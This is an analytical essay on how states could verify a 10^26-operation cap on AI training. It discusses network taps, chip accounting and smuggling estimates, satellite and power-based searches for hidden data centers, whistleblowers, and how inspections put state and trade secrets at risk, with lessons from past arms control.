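Two designs from 2026 monitor the data entering and leaving a group of machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out of a data center. If the verifying state later asks about some of that traffic, the inspected state must show that its declared work accounts for it. *A system overview* uses a similar device and describes how the verifying state can pick a customer's request to check. The inspected state retrieves the original data, and computers belonging to each side confirm that the data match the hashes. They then run the declared model on the request again and compare the answer with the recorded one. If a file is missing, the inspected state fails the check. A different answer leads to an investigation,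 because a technical fault could also have caused it.

If 300 randomly chosen requests all pass, the verifying state can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the records are false, assuming a check always exposes a false record. If the requests are similar in size, 1% of the customer work at the example site is about 4 × 10^23 operations, far too few to matter under the agreement. The greater danger is work that never appears in the records, perhaps because the inspected state has found a way to move data past the taps.

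Both designs are still mostly on paper. An engineering firm, Amodo Design, is testing whether taps can split the light in the fastest optical cables without disrupting the traffic. The draft's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors. The system is better suited to monitoring chips that serve models to customers than chips that train them. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, so their outside traffic is modest. A training run might occupy the entire cluster, so the taps would have to cover either all of it or the very fast links inside it.

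Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the traffic between groups of chips. The inspected state would divide the chips that serve its customers into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and a very slow one to the outside. Text takes up little space, so a group generating 1,000 tokens per second on each chip would send out only about half a megabyte a second. But to train a model with 200 billion parameters together, the groups would have to exchange around 400 gigabytes for each update, which would take more than four days at one megabyte a second. A group training alone would need about six years to reach 10^25 operations.

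This looks like one of the more practical ideas for the 10^26 agreement, because inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Its main weakness is that engineers keep finding ways to train models with less communication. The groups could also still generate answers for reinforcement learning elsewhere, since that involves running a model and sending out text.

### Making the chips keep the records

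Security features inside the chips could in principle make much of this detective work unnecessary. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing lets an approved program run on secret data without revealing the data. A chip with these features could sign a certificate for each job, recording its code, input data and result. It could also count its certificates, so that the inspected state could not delete one unnoticed. The verifying state would then have direct evidence of what the chips did, instead of having to infer it from cables and power meters.

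Some of this technology already exists. In a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK government's AI Security Institute used confidential computing to test AI models privately. A limited version of the certificates is available as open-source software.

The inspected state owns the chips and has plenty of time to attack them. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the current generation of chips nor the next was likely to be secure enough. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in comparable security technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Beijing also would not readily trust features designed by Nvidia, and Washington would not readily trust features designed by Huawei.

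A separate security processor attached to each chip could avoid some of these problems, because its designers could put security ahead of speed. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

### What a state could use now

| Method | Works with existing chips? | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
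| Chip counts, seals and cameras | Yes | Ready, given access |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Yes | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |
| Re-running sampled work | Yes | Exact for a small finished model; few experiments on training |
| Power measurement | Yes | Tests on single chips; simulations of whole sites |
| Network taps | Between servers, yes; between chips, only with redesigned equipment | Designs and early component tests |
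| Limits on network traffic | Yes, with minor changes | Proposal based on existing technology |
| Security features inside chips | Partly; secure versions probably need new chips | Pilots, with known weaknesses |

Baker and colleagues thought of a plausible answer to every method of cheating they identified, but they do not yet trust the technical methods against a state determined to cheat. They also think monitoring from outside the chip suits agreements that can tolerate fairly large errors. The 10^26 agreement can tolerate them in its early years, before the ceiling has fallen far.

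Until the technology improves, inspectors can make up for some of its weaknesses if the inspected state gives them more access. Scher and Thiergart point out, for example, that power measurements become much more useful if the verifying state can see the code for a while and record what each kind of work looks like in the power readings. Such access reveals some of the inspected state's secrets, so that state may agree to much less than the inspectors want.

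Staff are the other source of evidence that requires no new technology. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, and these lists may not include the people who built and maintained the data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state regularly send employees to an office that the verifying state controls. If everyone goes and all visits last equally long, the employer cannot easily tell who reported something. Each employee could check the part of the declaration that covers their own work and point out anything false.

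An engineer probably could not say whether a training run took 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but would very likely know whether it had started from an existing model. A technician might well know that the chips reserved for customers had been used all summer to train another model.

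## How can a state rule out undeclared data centers?

A good satellite photograph can prove that a data center exists, but to prove that a country has no undeclared ones, the verifying state would have to look everywhere and recognize everything it saw. It can only search in several ways and grow less suspicious as each search finds nothing, and a weak search that finds nothing is not very reassuring. The IAEA faces the same difficulty when it draws its broader conclusion that a country has no undeclared nuclear material.

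Under the 10^26 agreement, a rival would need about 32,000 H100-equivalents to exceed the ceiling in 90 days. The verifying state must rule out a hidden stock of that size at the start, and much smaller ones as the ceiling falls.

### Counting the world's chips

The verifying state can start by tracing AI chips, since only a few companies make them and those companies report their sales. Epoch AI, a research group, uses manufacturers' revenue, analysts' reports and big technology companies' spending on equipment to estimate who owns the world's AI chips, and publishes the estimates in a public database, *AI Chip Owners*.

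Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's figures to look for chips that were unaccounted for. Of about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to assorted other owners. These counts appear to be in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because the Chinese figure is close to the 1.2 million or so H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's report on smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), implies for China's legal purchases and own production.

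Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million missing chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site, since a hidden site cannot hold more chips than are missing. The limit is far too high to be reassuring for the 10^26 agreement. A million H100-equivalents could reach the agreement's ceiling in three days, and about a thirtieth of them could reach it in 90 days.

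Most of the missing chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the "other" owners, which include dozens of smaller cloud companies, national AI projects in countries such as France and Canada, and firms like Tesla, which told investors in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also counts most chips when the manufacturer books the sale, so some may still be with a company that assembles servers. It puts the Chinese chips in one category because public evidence shows roughly how many China bought or made, but not how they were divided among companies.

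A state can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the world's chips, or about three million. More than 12 million others had a known owner but no publicly confirmed location. The owner may also not be the user, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. A government could break the agreement using chips that belong to a well-known company. The verifying state therefore needs every chip to have a declared building where inspectors can find it.

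The accounts would have to be very accurate. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, that would put 14.5 million in the United States and 2 million in China. A hidden stock of 32,000 would be 1.6% of China's chips but only 0.2% of America's, so it would be harder for Beijing to detect one in the United States than for Washington to detect one in China.

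### Chips that entered China illegally

Epoch AI's total for Chinese customers leaves out chips that reached China in violation of American export controls, which it estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, or about 40 times what a rival would need to exceed the ceiling in 90 days.

The researchers estimated chip smuggling from both the export side and the Chinese side. On the export side, they added up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege went missing or were bound for China, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors have yet to prove most of this in court. The researchers then guessed that 25% of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion. On the Chinese side, they multiplied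 the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell.

The export evidence gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the resale evidence gave 700,000. Their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring. But averaging the two produced a narrower range than either had alone, and because some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence, the real uncertainty may well be larger than that range implies.

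A state can also compare trading partners' statistics. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Purchasing records can reveal even tiny deals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and other sources to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips bought by universities and research institutions.

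This evidence is better for establishing that chips entered China than for locating them now. Smuggled chips would not necessarily stay hidden, because China could declare them under an agreement. It would have more reason to do so if the United States promised not to pursue the buyers.

### What satellites and power records can find

Large data centers are easy to spot from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists identifying features that include a very large flat-roofed hall, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and clusters of cooling towers with big round fans. A warehouse may have an equally large hall, but trucks and loading areas surround it instead of this equipment.

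Analysts have used such images to estimate the size of Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, based partly on images of its cooling equipment. Epoch AI judged that one building was operating because its cooling-tower fans left colored traces of motion in the image. Another site in the region has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance. Either site could perform 10^26 operations in less than six weeks.

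Public lists of data centers are incomplete. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available figures for Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz have argued that little can be learned from images about how many chips a building holds or of what type. This is a serious problem for measuring a site but a smaller one for finding it, because the search only has to identify a suspicious building, which inspectors can then ask to see inside.

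Most of this experience comes from sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of how the evidence weakens as sites shrink. It also shows how long each site would need to reach the ceiling at 40% utilization.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | What has a similar power demand | Can outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
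|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | The largest industrial users and cryptocurrency mines | Yes; hiding it would be difficult but not impossible | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines, large hospitals | Mostly, unless the state is hiding it | 290 days |
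| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Much less often | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses | Not by its appearance or power use | 79 years |

Cooling equipment makes a 10,000-chip data center conspicuous. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field, but they produce 10 megawatts of heat. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings with less than about 18,500 square meters of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of big towers looks unusual. A 1,000-chip data center is less conspicuous because it uses the kind of cooling equipment found on many hotels and offices. A 100-chip data center fits in a 12-meter container, and 43% of American commercial buildings have cooling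 units similar to the ones it needs.

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts rests on one experiment. Joshua Clymer's image-recognition software found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. We can therefore infer little about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies, with better images and other sources, may be able to find smaller sites than Clymer could. But nobody in the experiment was trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state trying to hide one might have a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that outsiders could not rule it out.

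Electricity records can help a state find undeclared data centers, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, though they probably missed some, including in China. Inspectors could conceivably visit every data center of that size in a rival's territory. Checking smaller sites would be harder, because there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and other businesses use as much power. The verifying state would also need the rival's electricity companies to cooperate, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state could fairly easily hide a data center of any size from this kind of monitoring.

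Satellite images and power records work best together. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings that might contain a small data center, and one of them does. A method that flags 90% of data centers and 1% of other buildings would produce about 1,000 false leads. If a second method is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, only about ten other buildings would be flagged by both, and there is an 81% chance that the data center would be too. Sensors that detect vibration or noise could then help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but they are of little use in a search because they have to be close by.

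A data center is easier to detect by satellite if it uses more power, but the amount of compute each megawatt supports depends on the chips. At Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, each megawatt supports about 480 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates about 860 at a site in Abilene, Texas, that uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A secret site using Huawei's chips would therefore need nearly twice as much power as one with the same compute using Blackwell chips, which would make it easier to find. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. If that holds for training, a 10-megawatt site could have more than 45,000 H100-equivalents and exceed the ceiling in about two months.

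Better chips and a falling ceiling both reduce the size of the building that the verifying state must find, along with its heat, power use and other traces. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before any other part of verification. If the ceiling fell by a factor of six each year to match gains in efficiency, 900 H100s would be enough for a violation after two years, and satellites and power records are of little help in finding a site that small.

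### What people reveal

People who build, supply, maintain or live near a data center may notice what satellites miss. In Guizhou, a poor and mountainous Chinese province with many large data centers, residents told the Taipei Times (2026) about a new main road and jobs close to home. A small site in an existing building would leave far fewer such traces.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement and give human sources a larger role. Three of their six verification layers are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence, which can all produce evidence about hidden sites as well as declared ones. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear.

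A calculation shows why both views are reasonable. If each person who knows about a secret site has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 92% with 500 people but only 22% with 50. The 0.5% is invented, and nobody has good data on the true figure for a secret AI project.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept communications without the rival's consent. They can also look for unusual job changes, such as a group of data center engineers leaving known companies at the same time. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where AI researchers work. Intercepted communications are less likely to reveal AI training itself, because the chips exchange nearly all their data inside the data center.

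Secret intelligence is also harder to use once a state has it. A government may be convinced by a source it cannot name, but other governments cannot check the claim. The first government might therefore use the intelligence to decide where to request an inspection, and base any public accusation on what the inspectors find.

Several weak searches can together make a fairly strong case that a rival has no undeclared data center. Suppose satellites have an 80% chance of detecting a large hidden site, human sources 50% and chip accounting 40%. If their failures are independent, there is only a 6% chance that all three miss it, and a state that first put the chance of such a site at 20% would lower its estimate to 1.5% after finding nothing. For a small site, the detection chances might be 5%, 20% and 10%, and finding nothing would lower the estimate from 20% to only about 15%.

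### Following chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a state knows where every new chip goes, it has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no new ones can join the hidden stock. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm its arrival in a monitored data center. They would halt production at any factory where they could not do this.

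Tracking AI chips is plausible because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could also compare the number of finished chips with the materials that went into them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a public version of this accounting, which tracks how much advanced silicon, packaging and memory the main chip designers use.

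Another reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings is that a rival might split one training run across several smaller sites instead of using one large one. A complete count of chips would reveal that 32,000 were missing whether they were in one place or ten.

The industry's growth makes early tracking especially valuable. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the entire stock that Koopmanschap and Barten counted. If tracking had started at the beginning of 2026, it would have covered more than half of the world's AI compute by the end of the year. Each year of delay adds more chips that inspectors would have to find later.

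Tracking new chips does not help find chips that a state hid before signing, and those become more useful as training methods improve. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre would both track chip production, but Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists no measures in either to detect hidden sites. That looks like a serious gap, since millions of chips are already in use.

### China's own chips

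The argument for a one-time search depends on inspectors being able to watch all the factories, some of which are in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, produced 800,000 of them in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Because each is much weaker than Nvidia's latest chips, the 2026 total comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

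Huawei's production is a small share of the world's supply, but it is still a lot of chips for a verifying state to track. Huawei would make 32,000 H100-equivalents in less than two weeks. Even if the first search had found every hidden chip in China, a rival that diverted 4% of one year's production could exceed the ceiling in 90 days.

Understating what a known chip factory produces would be easier than building a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a state could not currently build a secret factory capable of making frontier AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex. Output at a known factory is harder to check. SMIC, the Chinese company that Huawei increasingly relies on, uses a less mature process than TSMC, and an outsider who knew how many silicon wafers it used would still have to estimate how many working chips came from each. A 4% error in that estimate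 would be enough to hide the 32,000 chips.

Counting high-bandwidth memory would not fully rule out undeclared data centers. Epoch AI expects about half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use a more common kind of memory, and another 430,000 or so to use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier. It assumes that this stockpile will be gone by the end of 2026. If so, the supply of high-bandwidth memory will become a better guide to the number of chips that depend on it, but not to the number that use the more common kind.

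Inspectors would therefore need to be inside or just outside the Chinese plants that make and package the chips, as American inspectors were permanently stationed outside a Soviet missile assembly plant under the INF Treaty. Beijing would presumably demand equally good information on Nvidia's production, much of which takes place in Taiwan. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how each country would check the other's controls. If the two could not agree on access to the factories, the verifying state would have to keep searching for undeclared data centers for as long as the agreement lasted.

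## Which secrets does checking compliance put at risk?

An inspector who counts chips in a data center, or follows them out of a factory, also sees things unrelated to the agreement, so a state may refuse access even when it is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons.

### How much inspectors must see, and how much they may

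In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspected state could arm in secret, and the verifying state could respond by arming too or by attacking. Without an agreement, the inspected state arms and both sides bear the costs. An agreement would avoid those costs, and the verifying state could use part of the savings to reward the inspected state for not arming.

The reward works only if a cheat risks losing it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the verifying state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k the cost of the effort. Let S be the saving from the agreement, which is also the largest possible reward, and W what a newly armed state would gain compared with being punished. If we ignore the discount on future gains, an agreement can hold when

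(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λW − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the new weapons become known or because the verifying state catches the effort early. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose S is 10, W is 40 and k is 1. If secret arming has a 5% chance of success in each period, a detection probability of about 5% is enough. If it has a 20% chance, the detection probability must be about 63%.

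That figure is a minimum. If satellites and spies can achieve it, the two states can do without inspections, as they did in SALT. Otherwise they need inspectors, who raise the probability of detection but also learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, the verifying state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state foresees this and refuses to allow that much access, so the detection probability that inspections can reach also has a maximum. If compliance requires 63% detection and inspections become too dangerous above 50%, no agreement is possible.

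The model implies that if inspections carried no such danger, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With enough access, inspectors would notice any cheating at once, so a state that cheated would gain no more than it could have by arming without an agreement. This result assumes that unlimited access makes detection certain, which is doubtful for a cluster of 1,000 chips in an ordinary building. The model also leaves out false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman acknowledge would make agreements harder to sustain.

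An AI arms race would be a race to train better models, so a stolen training method could upset the balance as much as a map of an air base would in a conventional rivalry.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed UN inspectors for years, even though it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996. To be sure the programs had ended, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programs but also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime, and nearly all the obstruction happened at sites like the palaces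 and the Special Security Office. Senior American officials mistook the obstruction for evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

The tapes are good evidence that a complying state can have a strong reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would have been avoided if inspections had not endangered the regime, but this is harder to accept. Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to avoid permanent inspections. A government already trying to remove Saddam might also have kept trying regardless of what the inspectors found.

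The period between the world wars is a cleaner test, because the same governments managed to limit one kind of weapon but not others. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could watch. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made commercial aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Allied inspectors had enforced such limits in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept inspectors itself. They would have seen how low its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Officials feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

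China might have a similar reason to resist a full count of its AI chips. The count would show its rival how few it had and perhaps which ones it had bought illegally.

In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman report little support for the alternative explanation that governments chose to limit warships because they saw them as offensive weapons. They looked for it in the conference transcripts and internal British and American discussions.

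The Cold War evidence is more mixed. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. Each side would pick up "collateral" information on matters outside the agreement, such as the quality of weapons and training. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, when it would have required inspections that neither side really wanted. By the time of SALT I in 1972, satellites could count missile launchers, so the inspections were no longer necessary. This sequence fits the theory, but the freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which may have been reason enough for Moscow to refuse.

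In the INF negotiations, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories. The two sides settled on narrower access, including a sensor at the gate of one Soviet plant that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet political leaders also came to believe that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, which inspections might expose without changing the balance of power.

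The Soviet change of mind makes the theory harder to test, because the theory depends on how much danger leaders perceive. If the only evidence that leaders perceived a severe danger is that they refused inspections, the theory cannot be proved wrong. American documents written before the negotiations help avoid this problem, but few internal Soviet records are available, and much of the evidence about Moscow comes from memoirs. In a later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) gives domestic politics a larger role and argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leaders or social unrest can make agreements possible. That seems to fit the INF Treaty, which followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power.

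### Is compute more like a warship or a cyber weapon?

The danger of inspections also depends on which technology the inspectors are checking. In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed comparing technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, which in most of their cases means civilian uses from military ones. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see more. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more secrets inspectors will come across that have nothing to do with the agreement.

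| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden uses easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on spies and satellites or on limited inspections |
| **Forbidden uses hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: agreements with close inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: no agreements |

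Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the same category as cyber weapons. A military system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and neither government will want to show its code to a rival.

A compute limit avoids part of this problem. The 10^26 ceiling applies to every training run, so inspectors do not need to know what a model is for. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could similarly have banned the manufacture of all mechanized vehicles. Inspectors would not have had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, but the economy would have lost both. The compute ceiling does less economic damage than such a ban would have done.

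Inspectors still need to know how large each run was. Outsiders can recognize a large data center, but they cannot see what its chips are computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that if inspectors relied on power readings alone, a machine could, in the worst case, hide more computation than its whole declared capacity. Extra access, such as permission to re-run the declared work, could cut this to about 6%. But re-running the work requires the inspected state's code and data, so the more reliable check also puts more secrets at risk.

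Compute looks much worse on the other property. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Daley contrasts missiles in fixed silos, which are easy to recognize, with biotechnology equipment, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and concludes that compute "sits uneasily between the cases".

At first, an agreement with a ceiling of 10^26 operations would most resemble the naval treaties, because forbidden runs would be very large even though the technology is used almost everywhere. As the ceiling fell, compute would become more like a cyber weapon, because a forbidden run on 900 chips could look like the ordinary work of a small company.

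Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data center computation but could after five years of serious effort, even if armies and intelligence agencies used AI for secret work. This depends on building equipment that can check a computation without revealing it. They still call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

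### Six secrets, ranked by harm

One way to rank the secrets is by what a rival could do with each if the agreement collapsed, and for how long. The order below is a judgement, and a state with different strengths and weaknesses might reasonably rank them differently.

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | How long it might stay useful | Whose secret it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Military and intelligence workloads | Learn about targets, plans and sources | Sometimes decades | The state's |
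| 2. Model weights | Run the model immediately and study its weaknesses | Months to a year or two | Usually a company's, but also important to the state |
| 3. Training methods | Get more out of every later training run | A year or more | Usually a company's, but also important to the state |
| 4. Location and reliability of data centers | Plan attacks or sabotage | Years | Both |
| 5. Training and user data | Train its own models, or learn about individual users | Years | Companies' and users' |
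| 6. Pace of research | Judge how far ahead or behind it is | Months | Both |

Military and intelligence workloads are the most important secrets to protect because exposing them could get people killed, and later research could not make up for the loss. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers away from other data centers and sensitive military installations, so that inspectors are less likely to discover secrets by accident.

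Exempting military data centers from inspection would be much riskier than the gap in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. That gap was tolerable because a bomb also needs nuclear material, which Iran would have had to get elsewhere. But a state could carry out an entire forbidden training run in one exempt data center with enough chips.

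A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A rival that stole them would get the result of a training run that might have occupied 30,000 chips for 100 days, though this advantage would fade as the rival's own methods improved. Stolen training methods would help with every later run. Under a strict ceiling, they might be more valuable than the weights, because better methods would be one of the few legal ways to pull ahead. *A system overview* assumes that a hostile verifying state will try to steal weights, code and training data.

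Inspectors could learn where a data center is vulnerable, for instance which substation or cooling plant would shut down the whole site if it failed. According to Daley, monitoring could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilize compute and which sites support national security work. The location of a large data center is often already known, and Vaynman (2021) points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that inspectors cannot give away the position of a site that commercial satellites already show.

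User data ranks fifth only because leaking it usually does little to change the balance of power, though it may be the worst leak for the people concerned. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), data brokers reportedly sold chatbot transcripts containing patient information that healthcare workers had entered. Checking a random sample of customer requests could expose similar information to the verifying state. If the users included officials or weapons engineers, their data would rank much higher.

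### State secrets and trade secrets

Baker and colleagues note that governments designing inspections have worried most about leaks that endanger security, and less about trade secrets. In 1984 the US Defense Department wanted a chemical weapons treaty to open all government facilities to inspectors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose a rule it could not accept at its own secret sites.

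Trade secrets cause a different political problem because the government that signs the treaty does not own them. An AI company could lose its best training methods and get little in return. A government can at least compensate the company, a remedy it does not have when an agent's identity is exposed. Chemical companies also risked losing trade secrets, and they pressed for limits on inspections before governments concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993.

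With AI, the same file may be both a commercial secret and a national security secret. Developers must protect model weights "for commercial or national security reasons", according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification. An intelligence agency may also use a model that a company sells to the public. Governments therefore cannot assume that a leak from a commercial data center would do only financial harm.

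### What harmless records reveal together

Suppose the inspected state declares a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations and later releases the model. The verifying state tests the model and finds it as good as one of its own that took 9 × 10^25 operations. It then knows that its rival's methods are about three times as efficient. If methods improve sixfold a year, the rival is about seven months ahead. The declaration and the public model are each harmless alone, but together they reveal the pace of research. Technical protections cannot prevent this if the agreement requires the exact number of operations. The inspected state could reveal less by showing only that the run was below the ceiling.

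The declared operations and chip-hours together also reveal the utilization achieved. If it rose from 40% in one run to 50% in the next, the verifying state would know the engineers had improved. Daley adds that a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model was due.

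Inspected states used to know fairly well what they needed to hide. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman argues that AI makes this much less clear, because software can combine a seemingly trivial detail with information from many other sources. The inspected state cannot easily find out what that software can do, because its rival keeps the software's capabilities secret.

A cautious state will then assume the worst and hand over less. Daley describes how this can leave more doubt about compliance, so the verifying state asks for more access, and the inspected state becomes more afraid of spying and shares even less. Better analysis could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even though it makes cheating easier to detect.

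The inspected state would benefit from being able to confirm exactly what the other side had collected, which Vaynman calls "demonstrable control". Human inspectors offer little of it. Their hosts can choose the route and confiscate their notes, but cannot stop them from looking around or remembering what they saw. Computer code can be written to keep only what the check requires, as an article in Lawfare points out.

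A state cannot know what a rival will later be able to learn from the information it hands over. Better software may find new patterns in it, or a leak may provide information that makes it more revealing. For example, if someone obtains a copy of a secret file years later, they can use the file's old hash to confirm that the copy is genuine. Encrypted records are at risk if someone eventually breaks the encryption. *A system overview* describes a design in which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form.

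Deleting records after a few years would reduce the danger, but how long to keep them depends on the secret. Training code may be obsolete after three years, while a record of intelligence work could still identify a living source. The verifying state also has a legitimate reason to want old records kept, because a defector might give it cause to re-examine a training run it had accepted years earlier.

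## Can compliance be shown without giving up those secrets?

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because anyone who measures a warhead well enough to confirm that it is real also learns something about its design. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need such measurements, because a state could otherwise dismantle fakes and hide its real weapons. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of revealing design secrets had kept such checks out of practical use for more than fifty years.

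### Checking a warhead without seeing it

The older solution is an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or no. It might measure the radiation from a closed container, compare the result with a list of attributes a warhead should have, and light a green or red lamp. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that a list detailed enough to describe real warheads may itself be secret, and that a fake might have every listed attribute. Inspectors can instead compare each object with a reference warhead they believe is genuine, perhaps because they chose it from a deployed missile.

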